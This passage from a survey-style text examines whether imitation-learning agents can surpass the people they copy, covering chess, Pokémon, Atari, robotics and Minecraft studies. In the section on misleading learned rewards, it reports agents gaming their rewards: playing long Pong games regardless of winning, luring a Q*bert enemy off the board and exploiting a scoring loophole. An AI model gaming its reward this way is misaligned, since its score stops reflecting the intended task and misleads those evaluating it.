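The bots' later ratings support the claim only for the weaker versions. Lichess rates maia1, which copied players rated around 1100, at 1510 in "rapid" games, which are fairly slow. This is about 400 points above the players it copied, a gain much like ChessFormer's. But Lichess rates maia9, which copied players rated 1900 to 1999, at only 1782, below the players it copied. Maia9 is rated 272 points higher than maia1, although the players it copied were rated about 800 points higher. These ratings are rough because they depend on who chooses to play the bots.

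In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues noticed the same pattern and judged the strongest Maia to be hundreds of rating points weaker than the players it imitates. They reported a similar shortfall in Go, where programs trained to imitate games by masters and top experts had reached only a middling expert level on online servers.

Their explanation is that strong players plan further ahead, and a network that picks moves without looking ahead cannot reproduce that planning. To test this, they combined Maia with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. With 50 trial continuations per move, search raised the strongest Maia's accuracy at predicting the moves of the players it was trained on from 53.2% to 54.3%. The weakest Maia improved by at most 0.2 percentage points.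 Search also made the programs much stronger, and with some settings they won more than 90% of their games against the same network without search.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) directly compares voting and search in Allie, a larger chess model trained on 91 million human games. Allie takes the players' ratings as an input, so it can be set to play at a chosen level. It played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Against opponents rated 2500, it performed at 2136 when it sampled its moves and at 2260 when it always played its top move, which is equivalent to a vote. Voting therefore added about 124 points but left Allie 240 points short of the players it was supposed to match. With search, and more of it on positions where a person would think longer, Allie performed at 2528.

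Allie's search relied on estimates of who was winning, which it had learned from the results of human games. Behaviour cloning ignores those results, so Allie had extra information, but it had no stronger teacher.

Better networks may still recover some of what the early ones missed. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which presents an architecture unrelated to Zhang's ChessFormer, describes Maia-3. This model predicts 57.1% of human moves without search, compared with 55.9% for Allie with search and 51.6% for the original Maia models on the same test. But a model that predicts players' moves more accurately does not necessarily beat them.

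### Three routes past the demonstrators

In chess, everyone faces roughly the same kinds of decision. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extend the theory to demonstrators who know different things. They describe three routes by which an imitator can outperform each of its sources:

- **Skill denoising** removes errors by voting. It requires that demonstrators respond to the same range of situations, that their errors are independent, and that the test contains only situations like those in the data.
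- **Skill selection** favours the better-informed source. It requires that people contribute more of the data in situations that they handle well.
- **Skill generalization** combines pieces of knowledge from different people to deal with situations that none of them could handle. It requires some common structure through which the pieces fit together.

Skill selection explains the earlier example of two puzzles, in which players mostly attempted the puzzle they could solve. It may also occur in ordinary game records. A Cornerstone player who always opens in the corner will supply most of the club's data on corner openings, and probably understands them better than anyone else.

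Theorem 2.1 in the taxonomy gives a condition for two demonstrators, A and B. Let r_A(s) and r_B(s) be their expected rewards in situation s, and let g_A(s) and g_B(s) be the shares of the data on s that came from each. A clone that samples can outscore both only if

E[(r_A(s) − r_B(s)) (g_A(s) − g_B(s))] > 0,

where the average is over the situations in the test. In words, whoever does better in a situation should tend to supply more of its data. The proof takes two lines. The clone's reward in s is g_A r_A + g_B r_B. Beating A requires that E[g_B (r_B − r_A)] is positive, beating B requires that E[g_A (r_A − r_B)] is positive, and adding the two gives the theorem.

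Suppose there are two puzzles, each solved by only one player, who supplied 90% of the data for that puzzle. The expression then equals 0.8. If the players supplied equal shares of the data, it equals 0 and the clone has no advantage.

The condition is necessary for the clone to beat both A and B, but not sufficient, because it holds exactly when the clone beats their average. Suppose A always solves the first puzzle, B never does, and each solves the second puzzle half the time. If A supplied 90% of the data on the first puzzle, the condition holds, but the clone scores 70% overall and A scores 75%.

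Abreu and colleagues tested the three routes on artificial facts. They kept the structure of a graph of real facts but replaced the names with invented ones, so that no pretrained language model could already know the answers. The resulting graph had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as who wrote a film or where someone died. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about the entities. The researchers trained language models on these paragraphs, then asked them to complete the facts.

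In the denoising experiment, each expert believed a random subset of the true facts and a random error in place of each of the others. A model trained on 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to a single expert's.

To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and varied each expert's knowledge by cluster. Even in runs where the experts knew just 1% of the facts overall, the models approached perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about other subjects. The false beliefs again came from substituting one entity for another of the same type, so voting may have contributed to these results too.

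Generalization was much harder. Each test question required two facts that no single expert knew both of. For example, a question might ask which award a film's screenwriter had received, when one expert knew who the screenwriter was and another knew the award. To teach the model how such questions work, the training data included 80,000 two-step facts for which one expert knew both halves. A model with about a billion parameters, trained on these and on millions of paragraphs of single facts, answered 34% of the test questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing with simple statistics. More varied wording in the paragraphs raised accuracy to 37%.

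The model's accuracy rose above 60% when it could write down the intermediate answer first. Naming the screenwriter splits the question into two, each of which some expert could answer. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization back into selection.

The paper also offers a theoretical account of when a model will learn to combine facts. A model that prefers simple solutions should do so once memorising all the two-step examples would take more storage than keeping the single facts and a rule for joining them. There were 80,000 two-step examples and only 54,500 single facts, so combining facts seems to require less storage unless the rule itself takes up a lot. An accuracy of 34% suggests that real training follows this preference for simplicity only loosely.

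### Different priors and tacit knowledge

Two years earlier, the economist Tom Cunningham (2023) had worked out a similar list in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. He calls the three routes noise, specialization and interpolation, and illustrates the last with a small linear model. Each question has three attributes, each equal to +1 or −1, and its answer is the sum of the attributes after each is multiplied by its own unknown weight, w₁, w₂ or w₃. Suppose the weights are 5, 2 and 1. One person sees that (1, 1, 1) gives 8 and (1, −1, 1) gives 4, and can deduce that w₂ is 2. Another sees that (1, 1, 1) gives 8 and (1, 1, −1) gives 6, and can deduce that w₃ is 1. Neither can be sure of the answer to (1, −1, −1), but a computer that has learned from both sets of answers can work out that it is 8 − 4 − 2, or 2.

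This works because both people recorded only what they had seen. Cunningham conjectures that if they had also written down guesses about every other question, the computer would learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than each person on the questions that person knew. He gives the example of astrology, where the people who write most are not the best informed, so an imitator of their writing will sound like an astrologer.

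Cunningham adds two mechanisms that the taxonomy lacks. One is that a computer may draw better conclusions than people from the same records because it has different priors (expectations about which patterns are likely). A model trained to predict centuries of astronomical observations might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. The prompt would then matter, because the model would tend to answer a question about where Venus will be as an astronomer would, but complete an unfinished log entry by predicting the observation itself. In 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had outperformed people this way.

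The other mechanism is tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgements but cannot put into words. Many people can recognise a persuasive essay they could not have written. A computer that has learned to predict their verdicts can search for an essay they would rate highly. Cunningham gives the example of a summarisation system trained on people's ratings of summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he cautions that the human writers may not have been aiming at what the raters wanted. Training of this kind is no longer behaviour cloning, since the system learns from people's evaluations as well as from what they produce.

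To say how far an imitator has gone beyond people, Cunningham distinguishes four senses of "superhuman". Let a be the correct answer to a question, âᵢ the answer of person i, n the number of people and E the average over questions. A computer's average squared error must be no greater than the following:

| Sense | Standard to match | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average of the individuals' errors | (1/n) Σ E[(a − âᵢ)²] |
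| Medium | The error of the people's average answer | E[(a − (1/n) Σ âᵢ)²] |
| Strong | The error of the best individual | minᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²] |
| Super-strong | The error of whoever is closest on each question | E[minᵢ (a − âᵢ)²] |

ChessFormer's result is superhuman in the strong sense, because the model is compared with the best player in the data. The clone that scores 90% on the two puzzles is also superhuman in the strong sense, since neither player scores more than 50%. But it is not super-strong, because each puzzle has a player who always solves it.

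Cunningham says that super-strong performance requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. This seems too strict for numerical answers. If two people guess 90 and 110 and the truth is 100, their average beats both of them on that question, only because averaging removes noise. His claim is more convincing for problems where each person either knows the answer or doesn't.

### Mistakes that voting cannot remove

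Low-temperature sampling is least useful with a single demonstrator who has consistent faults. If a player chooses a losing move 70% of the time in some position, a clone sampled at low temperature will choose it every time. Recording more of that player's games only increases the clone's confidence in the move. Adding other players helps if they have different faults, but players who learned from the same book or teacher may share the same ones.

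A more basic limit is that changing the temperature never changes the order of the clone's moves, because it raises all their probabilities to the same power. A move ranked second at a temperature of 1 is still second at 0.1. Voting can suppress bad moves that some demonstrators play, but it can't promote a good move that hardly any of them play. Zhang and colleagues likewise found "just denoising of errors" in ChessFormer and no evidence of new abstract reasoning. Abreu and colleagues note that their three routes leave out skill discovery, which means acquiring abilities that none of the sources had.

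In Cornerstone, one stone can sometimes threaten to complete two squares at once, and the opponent can block only one. If no member of the club has noticed this, such moves will appear in the record only by accident. A clone of the club will rank them low, and at temperature 0 it will almost never play them.

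## Using scores and rankings to improve on recorded play

Double threats, in which one stone threatens two squares at once, are rare in the Cornerstone club's record, but the record also lists each game's winner. A method that uses these results can favour a double threat because the player who made it won.

The ceiling argument assumes that training ends with a model that reproduces the plain mixture of the demonstrators' play. Nearly all methods that use scores or rankings to improve on recorded play drop this assumption. They differ in their training target and in what they need besides the recordings, which ranges from a list of names to a simulator.

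### Keeping only the best games

The simplest method is to delete the losers' moves and clone the rest. With unlimited data, the clone of the winners then plays action a in state s with probability

π_win(a|s) = π̄(a|s) · P(win | s, a) / P(win | s),

where π̄ is the mixture of all the players and P(win | s, a) is the share of games won by players who chose a in s. Suppose the members choose a quiet move 90% of the time and win half of those games, and choose a double threat 10% of the time and win 90% of those. They win 54% overall. Filtering raises the double threat's probability from 10% to 17%, and if the games then continue as before, the clone wins about 57%. This is an improvement, but a small one, because most of the winners also played the quiet move.

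Training only on won games can make a clone worse. Suppose one move always leads to a draw, and a gamble wins 30% of the time and loses 70%. Only the gamble appears in won games, so the clone always gambles. If a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, its expected return is −0.4, compared with 0 for the drawing move.

Keeping only the best play also shrinks the training set. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tried cloning only the best demonstrations from sets of 9 to 40. No cutoff worked better than using the whole set, probably because too little was left to learn from.

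Filtering worked better for Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*. They had more recordings of simulated robots, some by experts and some much worse, and kept only stretches in which hand-written rules rated several actions in a row as good. On a task of sweeping a block to a target, experts produced 23% of the data that passed the loosest filter, and a clone trained on that data succeeded in 53% of attempts. With the strictest filter, the experts' share was 84% and the clone succeeded in 95% of attempts. On a second task, putting a lid on a box, success rose from 50% to 87% as the filter tightened and then levelled off, even though the strictest filter still raised the experts' share.

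### Asking for a win

An engineer can keep the lost games in the training data and give the network each game's result as an extra input. The network learns to predict the action from the state and the result, and the engineer sets the result to "win" when the agent plays. The Decision Transformer, a well-known example, uses the total future reward as its extra input. The chess model Allie applies the same idea to skill by taking players' ratings as an input.

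With unlimited data, conditioning the network on a win in Cornerstone produces the same play as cloning only the won games, including the same tendency to gamble. Conditioning helps when data is limited, because the lost games still help the network learn how positions resemble each other. Conditioning on a higher score than anyone recorded is riskier, since the network has no examples of such play.

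Yang and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer on eight simulated control tasks, and it did worse on every one than a model trained simply to copy the expert recordings. On the lid task, it succeeded in 42% of attempts, compared with 55% for the copying model. The Decision Transformer was at a disadvantage because it had to rely on rewards converted from written descriptions of the recordings.

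### Estimating skill from names

Even a record without results can help if it includes the players' names. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that every player follows the same good policy π\* some of the time and otherwise picks one of the |A| available actions at random:

πᵢ(a|s) = ρᵢ(s) π\*(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|.

Here ρᵢ(s) is player i's skill in state s, between 0 and 1. The method, ILEED, adjusts π\* and all the skills together until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. The agent then acts according to π\* instead of the mixture.

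Suppose in a position with 48 legal moves, Ann plays the centre 90% of the time and Ben plays it 30% of the time, and both spread their other moves evenly. The model fits these moves if the centre is the good move and skill is about 0.90 for Ann and 0.29 for Ben. It fits them equally well if Ann's play, slips included, is the good policy. Beliaev and colleagues prove that their method recovers the right policy only under further assumptions about how the skills needed in different states are related. The model would also count a mistake that all the players share as skill, as a clone does at low temperature.

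In one test, ILEED learned from recordings of six people steering a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. It succeeded in an average of 66.4% of attempts across seven combinations of stronger and weaker operators, compared with 61.6% for the best cloning method. The gain was 7 percentage points when only the two weakest operators supplied the data, but it disappeared when all six did. On chess endgames, ILEED ranked five groups of players in the correct order of strength without seeing their ratings, though its skill estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

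ILEED helped more when demonstrators had different strengths. In one experiment, three simulated demonstrators each mastered one of three tasks and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. ILEED's policy scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When the demonstrators acted well half the time outside their speciality, the policy scored 0.86, slightly below the best demonstrator's 0.90. Even the first result came from uniformly random errors, which match the model's assumption.

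### Joining good halves of different recordings

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on recorded states, actions and rewards, without letting it make new attempts. Its main advantage over filtering is that it can combine parts of different recordings.

An example maze has an entrance, a bridge in the middle and an exit that earns a reward of 1. Ann starts at the entrance ten times, and each time she reaches the bridge and turns left into a dead end. Ben also starts at the entrance ten times, always taking a path that leads nowhere. In ten more recordings he starts at the bridge, turns right and reaches the exit, so neither player has ever gone all the way from the entrance to the exit.

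| Method | At the entrance | At the bridge | Success from the entrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of all recordings | Heads for the bridge half the time | Turns right half the time | 25% |
| Filtering, or asking for success | No successful example | Turns right | Depends on a guess |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Heads for the bridge | Turns right | 100% |

The clone in the table considers only where it is, not how it got there. Offline reinforcement learning estimates the value Q of each action by adding the immediate reward r to the value of the best action in the next state s′:

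Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over the next actions a′.

Turning right at the bridge is worth 1 and turning left is worth 0, so reaching the bridge is worth 1. Heading for the bridge from the entrance is therefore also worth 1, even though every recorded player who did so ended up at a dead end.

This works only if the recordings share a state, or pass through states that the network treats as similar. It also requires rewards. The action with the highest estimated value may be one that nobody tried, so the network's estimate has no recorded outcome behind it. If the estimate is too high, the error spreads back to the values of earlier states, and it goes uncorrected because the agent never tries the action during training. Most offline methods therefore keep the agent close to the recorded actions, so it usually can't learn a good move that nobody played.

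### Metamon and a decade of Pokémon battles

Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of offline reinforcement learning on human play in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*. Their system, Metamon, learned from battles on the website Pokémon Showdown, where players discover the details of their opponent's team only gradually. The site's logs record battles from a spectator's view, so the researchers reconstructed each player's view, using statistics on popular teams to fill in what a battle never revealed. This gave them about 950,000 records from 475,000 human battles.

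They trained agents to minimise a weighted version of the cloning penalty,

L = −Σ w(h, a) log π(a|h),

where h is the battle so far. With w = 1 for every move, this is behaviour cloning. In one alternative, w is 1 if the estimated value of the recorded move exceeds the average value of the moves the policy would choose, and 0 otherwise. This filters single moves instead of whole battles, so a good move in a lost battle still counts.

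The agents trained by reinforcement learning beat clones of every size, and the exact form of the weight made little difference. But part of their advantage came from a flaw in the data. The logs were missing some of the chosen moves, and the researchers had filled them in with a small model's guesses. When they used better guesses, a 15-million-parameter clone outperformed an earlier 200-million-parameter one, while the reinforcement learning agents didn't improve, apparently because they had already learned to ignore the bad labels.

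Against people on the site, the largest agent trained only on human battles had an estimated 41% to 58% chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, depending on the version of the game. The very best players have a 74% to 90% chance. The recorded results therefore helped the agent reach roughly the level of an average player in a fairly expert community, but not clearly exceed it.

To improve further, the agents needed new battles, so Grigsby and colleagues had them play each other and added those battles to the training data, until about four fifths of the five million records came from agents. The final agent, which also estimated values more accurately, had a 64% to 80% chance of beating a random opponent and ranked in the top tenth of active players. The researchers had deliberately given the agents unusual teams. When they used realistic teams instead, the agent won about 60% of its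 battles against its previous version but did not improve consistently against people. Replays suggested that it played as if every opponent would act like its previous version.

### Learning a reward from rankings

Sometimes nobody can score a recording, but people can say which of two is better. Brown, Goo and colleagues built T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, for this case. A neural network assigns a reward r̂(s) to each state, and R̂ is the sum of these rewards along a recording. If recording j ranks above recording i, the network's penalty for the pair is

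−log [ exp(R̂ⱼ) / (exp(R̂ᵢ) + exp(R̂ⱼ)) ].

The penalty is 0.13 if the totals are 3 for the better recording and 1 for the worse, and 2.13 if they are reversed. After training on many pairs, the network supplies the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning.

An agent trained this way can outperform all the recorded play it learned from. If a robot runs further in the better recordings, the network may learn that further is always better, and the agent can then run further than any demonstrator did. The agent also encounters situations that are not in the recordings, so a second premise of the ceiling argument no longer holds. However, the agent needs a lot of practice. In the experiments, it trained for 50 million frames on each Atari game.

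Brown and colleagues first used 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents and ranked them by their true scores, which they hid from the network. In the best of three training runs, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32. They then repeated the test with recordings of human novices:

| Game | Best novice | T-REX |
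|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |

The two failures are maze games in which the player has to balance several objectives. The rankings don't have to be perfect. When paid online workers compared videos of the earlier demonstrations, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. It failed completely in Enduro, where the workers' majority choices were right only 59% of the time. On most of the simulated robot tasks, ranking an improving learner's attempts by time, with the latest as the best, worked about as well as using the true rankings. This suggests that recordings of a beginner who is still learning could be used without anyone having to rank them.

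### Making rankings with noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for anyone to rank anything. Their method, D-REX, has four steps:

1. Clone the demonstrations.
2. Let the clone play, replacing its action with a random one with probability ε. For Atari games, they used five values of ε from 0.02 to 1 and recorded 20 games at each.
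3. Rank the games by noise, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking as in T-REX, and train a new agent on it.

Features that become rarer as noise increases probably matter for good play, so the network learns to reward them. This works only if the clone plays clearly better than random.

They also proved a condition under which the new agent is certain to beat the demonstrations' average return J(D). If J\* is the best possible return and γ the discount factor, the condition is

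J\* − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ).

The term ‖ε‖ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and ε_Φ measures how far the new agent's behaviour is from optimal. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is bad, because there is more room for improvement. But small errors in the reward add up over a long task. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01 per state, the demonstrator's return must be more than 2 points below the best possible.

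D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three training runs. Part of this improvement could have come from staying alive longer, so the researchers also trained agents that earned a point for every time step. D-REX did better than these agents in every Atari game except Pong.

### When the learned reward misleads

Pong was also the game in which D-REX failed to beat its demonstrations, averaging −9.5 points against the demonstrators' 3.7. T-REX had trouble with Pong too, learning a reward that favoured long games whether or not the agent won them. Rankings show which recordings are better but not why, so a reward based on the wrong reason can still fit every ranked pair. The error may appear only when an agent pursues that reward further than any demonstrator did.

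A high score doesn't prove that the learned reward was right. T-REX scored more than 32,000 in Q\*bert from demonstrations that never exceeded 800, but its learned reward matched the true score poorly in games that went better than the demonstrations. The agent had found a repeatable trick of luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In the same game, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

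*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises two more objections. The first is that adding noise may not always make play worse in complex tasks, which would put some of D-REX's rankings in the wrong order. For example, a clone stuck against a wall might do better with some random moves. The second is that both methods stop updating the reward before the new agent starts to practise, so nothing corrects it when the agent reaches states unlike those in the demonstrations.

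### Demonstrators held back by their equipment

Some demonstrators know what to do but can't do it well with the controls they have. A joystick may move only one joint or axis of a robot arm at a time, so even an expert's recordings are slow and jerky. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses such recordings only to measure progress. A network learns to give a state the value δⁿ if the demonstrator reached the goal n steps later. With δ = 0.95, a state 20 steps from the goal is worth 0.36 and one 10 steps away is worth 0.60. The agent's reward is the increase in this value from one step to the next, so the reward doesn't depend on copying the demonstrator's actions.

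An earlier version of this idea gave states outside the demonstrations a value near zero, which discouraged the agent from looking for shortcuts. Li and colleagues instead find stretches of the agent's own attempts that begin and end in states whose values the network estimates with confidence, then fill in the values of the states in between.

In a simulated maze, the demonstrator had only a tenth of the robot's acceleration. The agent reached the goal every time, while a clone reached it in 12% of attempts. Most of the benefit seems to have come from rewarding progress, since the earlier version averaged 113 steps and the new one 100. On a real arm that had to pick up an object, the agent took 12 seconds (11 in the conference version by Li, Jain and colleagues, 2026), while a clone took 100. The method suits only tasks with a clear final state, such as an object in its place.

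### Critiques in words

Because a score or rank doesn't show what was wrong with a recording, Yang and colleagues attach a short description to every recorded action. It covers how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good and how to correct the movement. They start with a small set of expert recordings and a larger set of mixed quality. They train a small language model to predict the descriptions from states and actions. The policy then clones the experts, with an extra penalty when its action makes the description of the expert's action less likely.

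This raised success on the lid task from 55% for plain cloning to 80%, and on a task of pushing two blocks from 34% to 47%. Reducing the descriptions to a single reward gave 64% on the lid task and 39% on the block task. Replacing the sentences with a few fixed categories gave 82% and 40%, so on the lid task the separate kinds of feedback mattered more than the wording. Unlike T-REX, the method isn't designed to surpass the experts, since the extra penalty disappears once the policy's actions fit the experts' descriptions as well as the experts' own actions do.

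It also depends on rules that programmers wrote for each task, based on measurements such as the distance to an object. When Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini model write the descriptions, success on the lid task fell back to 55%, about the same as when they randomly shuffled the rule-based descriptions. The model's advice on how to correct a movement matched the rules only 19% of the time.

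## Recording volunteers and paid players

Filtering, ranking and offline reinforcement learning all need recordings to start from. If Cornerstone had no club, someone would have to find people willing to play it and record their games.

### Making a record from scratch

The first step is to write software that records each state with the action the player took in it. For a board game, a list of moves is enough, because anyone who knows the rules can rebuild the positions. Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) used a similar method for five Atari games in *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset*. They put a console emulator on a website and saved only the starting state and the player's inputs. The emulator is deterministic, so they could replay the inputs to recover the picture and score at every step. They left out games such as Pong because a paddle controller's noisy signal is almost impossible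 to repeat exactly.

Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) recorded people playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials to make tools and buildings, for *MineRL*. Their plugin saved every message between a player's computer and the server, so the team could later re-create a session with different graphics. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) used a Minecraft recorder that saved the picture, key presses and mouse movements 20 times a second. It stopped players from changing the graphics settings, so the recordings looked like the game the agent would later play. OpenAI paid its players about $160,000, but only about $90,000 bought data that contributed to the results. Some of the rest paid for recordings spoiled by bugs in the recorder.

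Kurin and colleagues let anyone play on their website. Guss and colleagues advertised a public server on the usual lists of Minecraft servers and asked players for consent before recording them. Baker and colleagues posted an offer on Upwork, a website for freelancers, and picked the first ten players at random from those who applied within a day. They paid $20 an hour and didn't ask for experience.

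The instructions matter because players only record what they choose to do. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes how DeepMind dealt with this in the Playroom, a simulated set of rooms full of toys and household objects. People played in pairs. The setter received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", looked around and turned it into a specific request, which the solver carried out. The 24 basic prompts and up to ten modifiers led to 320,144 different instructions.

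A year later the same team built a larger environment, the Playhouse. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, explain why they didn't simply let people play freely there. Players might settle into a few favourite activities, and the recordings would contain few examples of simple abilities that people take for granted, such as recognising an object. Fully scripting every session would avoid these problems, but the researchers would have to anticipate everything the agent might need to learn.

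The last step is to remove recordings that would teach the wrong thing. Kurin and colleagues discarded games with a score of zero to exclude visitors who had only opened and closed the game. In Baker and colleagues' recordings, players pressed nothing in 35% of frames, but early clones often did nothing in more than 95%. Deleting idle frames made the clones craft more items, and deleting only runs of three or more idle frames worked slightly better than deleting all of them.

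### Skill, pay and the interface

The Atari volunteers varied widely in skill, with scores in Q\*bert ranging from 25 to 41,425. To find out how much this mattered, Kurin and colleagues trained some agents on all the recorded games and others on only the highest-scoring ones, using a method that combines imitation with offline reinforcement learning.

| Game | Random play | Agent trained on all games | Agent trained on top 5% | Best volunteer |
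|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 156 | 125 | 144 | 3,355 |
| Q\*bert | 162 | 146 | 545 | 41,425 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 211 | 250 | 418 | 29,311 |
| Video Pinball | 30,368 | 8,823 | 17,775 | 67,150 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 7 | 36 | 27,900 |

In every game, agents trained on the top 5% of playthroughs did better than agents trained on the full set. But in two games, even the agents trained on the best play did worse than random moves. An earlier project had recorded a much stronger Q\*bert player, whose worst game scored 80,700. Its agent averaged about 5,134 points after learning from roughly a twentieth as many recorded steps. Kurin and colleagues attributed their lower scores in three of the games to weaker and more varied volunteers. The two projects also trained their agents somewhat differently, so the comparison is only rough.

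Recording good players doesn't guarantee a good clone either. Most of the MineRL recordings show expert play, by a standard that Guss and colleagues set using people with at least five years' experience of Minecraft. Their clone collected an average of 43.9 units of wood in a tree-chopping task, where people reached the maximum of 64. It scored 4 out of 100 when it had to find a distant target, barely more than random play. Recruiting better players would not necessarily have closed this imitation gap.

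The recording interface can help people play better. In an Atari game, someone may know what to do but react too slowly. For *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) therefore had people play almost frame by frame instead of at normal speed. Over 117 hours and 20 games, the players made nearly optimal decisions and matched or beat known human records. For a new game, giving players more time to think may be easier than finding better players.

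Payment affects what people try to do. Kurin and colleagues did not pay players but showed them two progress bars that compared their score with the best human result and with an AI system's. Guss and colleagues paid players in server currency, in proportion to the reward they earned. For open-ended play, they paid only for time, because paying for particular achievements would have given players a goal. An hourly wage gives players little reason to hurry or to win. One remedy is a bonus for success, such as the $5 ARC Prize offered for each solved puzzle game, although a player who cares only about the bonus has no reason to solve the game efficiently.

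### What larger collections bought

The main collections differ in size by a factor of hundreds:

| Collection | Recorded play | Players | Agent after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurin and colleagues, Atari | About 45 hours | Unpaid web visitors | Often no better than random play |
| Guss and colleagues, Minecraft | More than 500 hours | Mostly experienced, paid in game currency | 43.9 units of wood, against 64 for people |
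| *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, Playroom | About two years | Pairs following prompts | 59% of instructions, against over 90% for people |
| Abramson and colleagues, Playhouse | 2.94 years | Pairs following prompts | Just over 70%, or three quarters of the human rate |
| Baker and colleagues, Minecraft | 4,500 hours, plus 70,000 hours of web video | Freelancers at $20 an hour | 0.19 crafting tables an hour, against 5.44 for the freelancers |

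Each Playhouse session needed two people, so at OpenAI's hourly rate the recordings would have cost about a million dollars. In the Playroom, each doubling of the training set raised scores on automated tests by about the same amount. Agents trained with plain behaviour cloning carried out only 20% of the Playroom instructions. Adding training objectives, such as judging whether a picture and an instruction belonged together, raised this to 37%. The best agent also earned rewards when a second network misclassified its behaviour as a person's.

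Once an agent has learned from a large collection, it may need very little new recording to learn another skill. The Playhouse agent could not clear a table, because nobody had been asked to do so in its training data. About an hour of demonstrations brought it close to its best performance on the task. Learning to handle and describe an unfamiliar object, a drum, took less than 12 hours of demonstrations.

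### OpenAI's use of paid players to label web video

OpenAI's freelancers had a different role from the other players in the table. Baker and colleagues used the paid recordings to work out the missing key presses in Minecraft videos from the web:

1. They trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of paid play. It inferred the player's input at each moment from the frames before and after.
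2. They searched the web for Minecraft videos and found about 270,000 hours. They discarded segments with logos, players' faces or the wrong game mode, using a classifier trained on 8,800 labelled images. About 70,000 hours were left.
3. The inverse dynamics model labelled every frame of these videos with an action.
4. They trained a network with half a billion parameters to clone the labelled play.

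Inferring an action from recorded play is much easier than choosing the next one. If a menu opens in the next frame, the player must have pressed the key that opens it. A clone has only past frames, so it must predict what the player intends to do. On the same recordings, the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a clone. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. Clones trained on labels from a model that used only 100 hours of recordings crafted about as much as clones trained on labels from a model that used the full set, so Baker and colleagues estimate that about $2,000 worth of recordings would probably have been enough. Paying people to play for 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million.

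The freelancers therefore didn't have to play well, as long as they used the controls in enough different situations. The clone imitated the people in the videos, and many of those videos came from searches for beginners' guides.

The clone chopped down trees, swam, hunted animals and made a few simple items. It crafted tables at about 3.5% of the freelancers' rate, but this probably reflects its tendencies as well as its ability. Further cloning on 420 hours of freelancers building basic houses, recorded for about $8,000, multiplied the rate by 213, to around 40 tables an hour, many more than a player needs. This version also made stone tools, which the original clone never did.

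Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. This requires a long series of intermediate items, and the agent earned a reward for each one. Training took about 1.3 million episodes, or nearly 25 years of play. An agent that started from random behaviour never learned to collect wood reliably, while one that started from the clone learned to build a furnace but couldn't smelt iron in it.

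The best agent had an extra stage of cloning before reinforcement learning began, on about 3,000 hours of video from the opening minutes of games. Its success rates were close to those of people with the same goal, and in two cases higher:

| Item obtained within ten minutes | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

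The reinforcement stage also needed a penalty for departing too far from the clone's behaviour. The clone had learned something about furnaces from the videos, but the agent got no reward for this knowledge until it could gather everything a furnace requires. Without the penalty, the agent apparently lost such skills while practising the earlier steps, and it never got past wood, sticks and crafting tables.

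The NitroGen project later gathered roughly as much video as OpenAI had labelled, but it could read the inputs from controller displays visible in the videos instead of inferring them this way.

### Showing the demonstrator less

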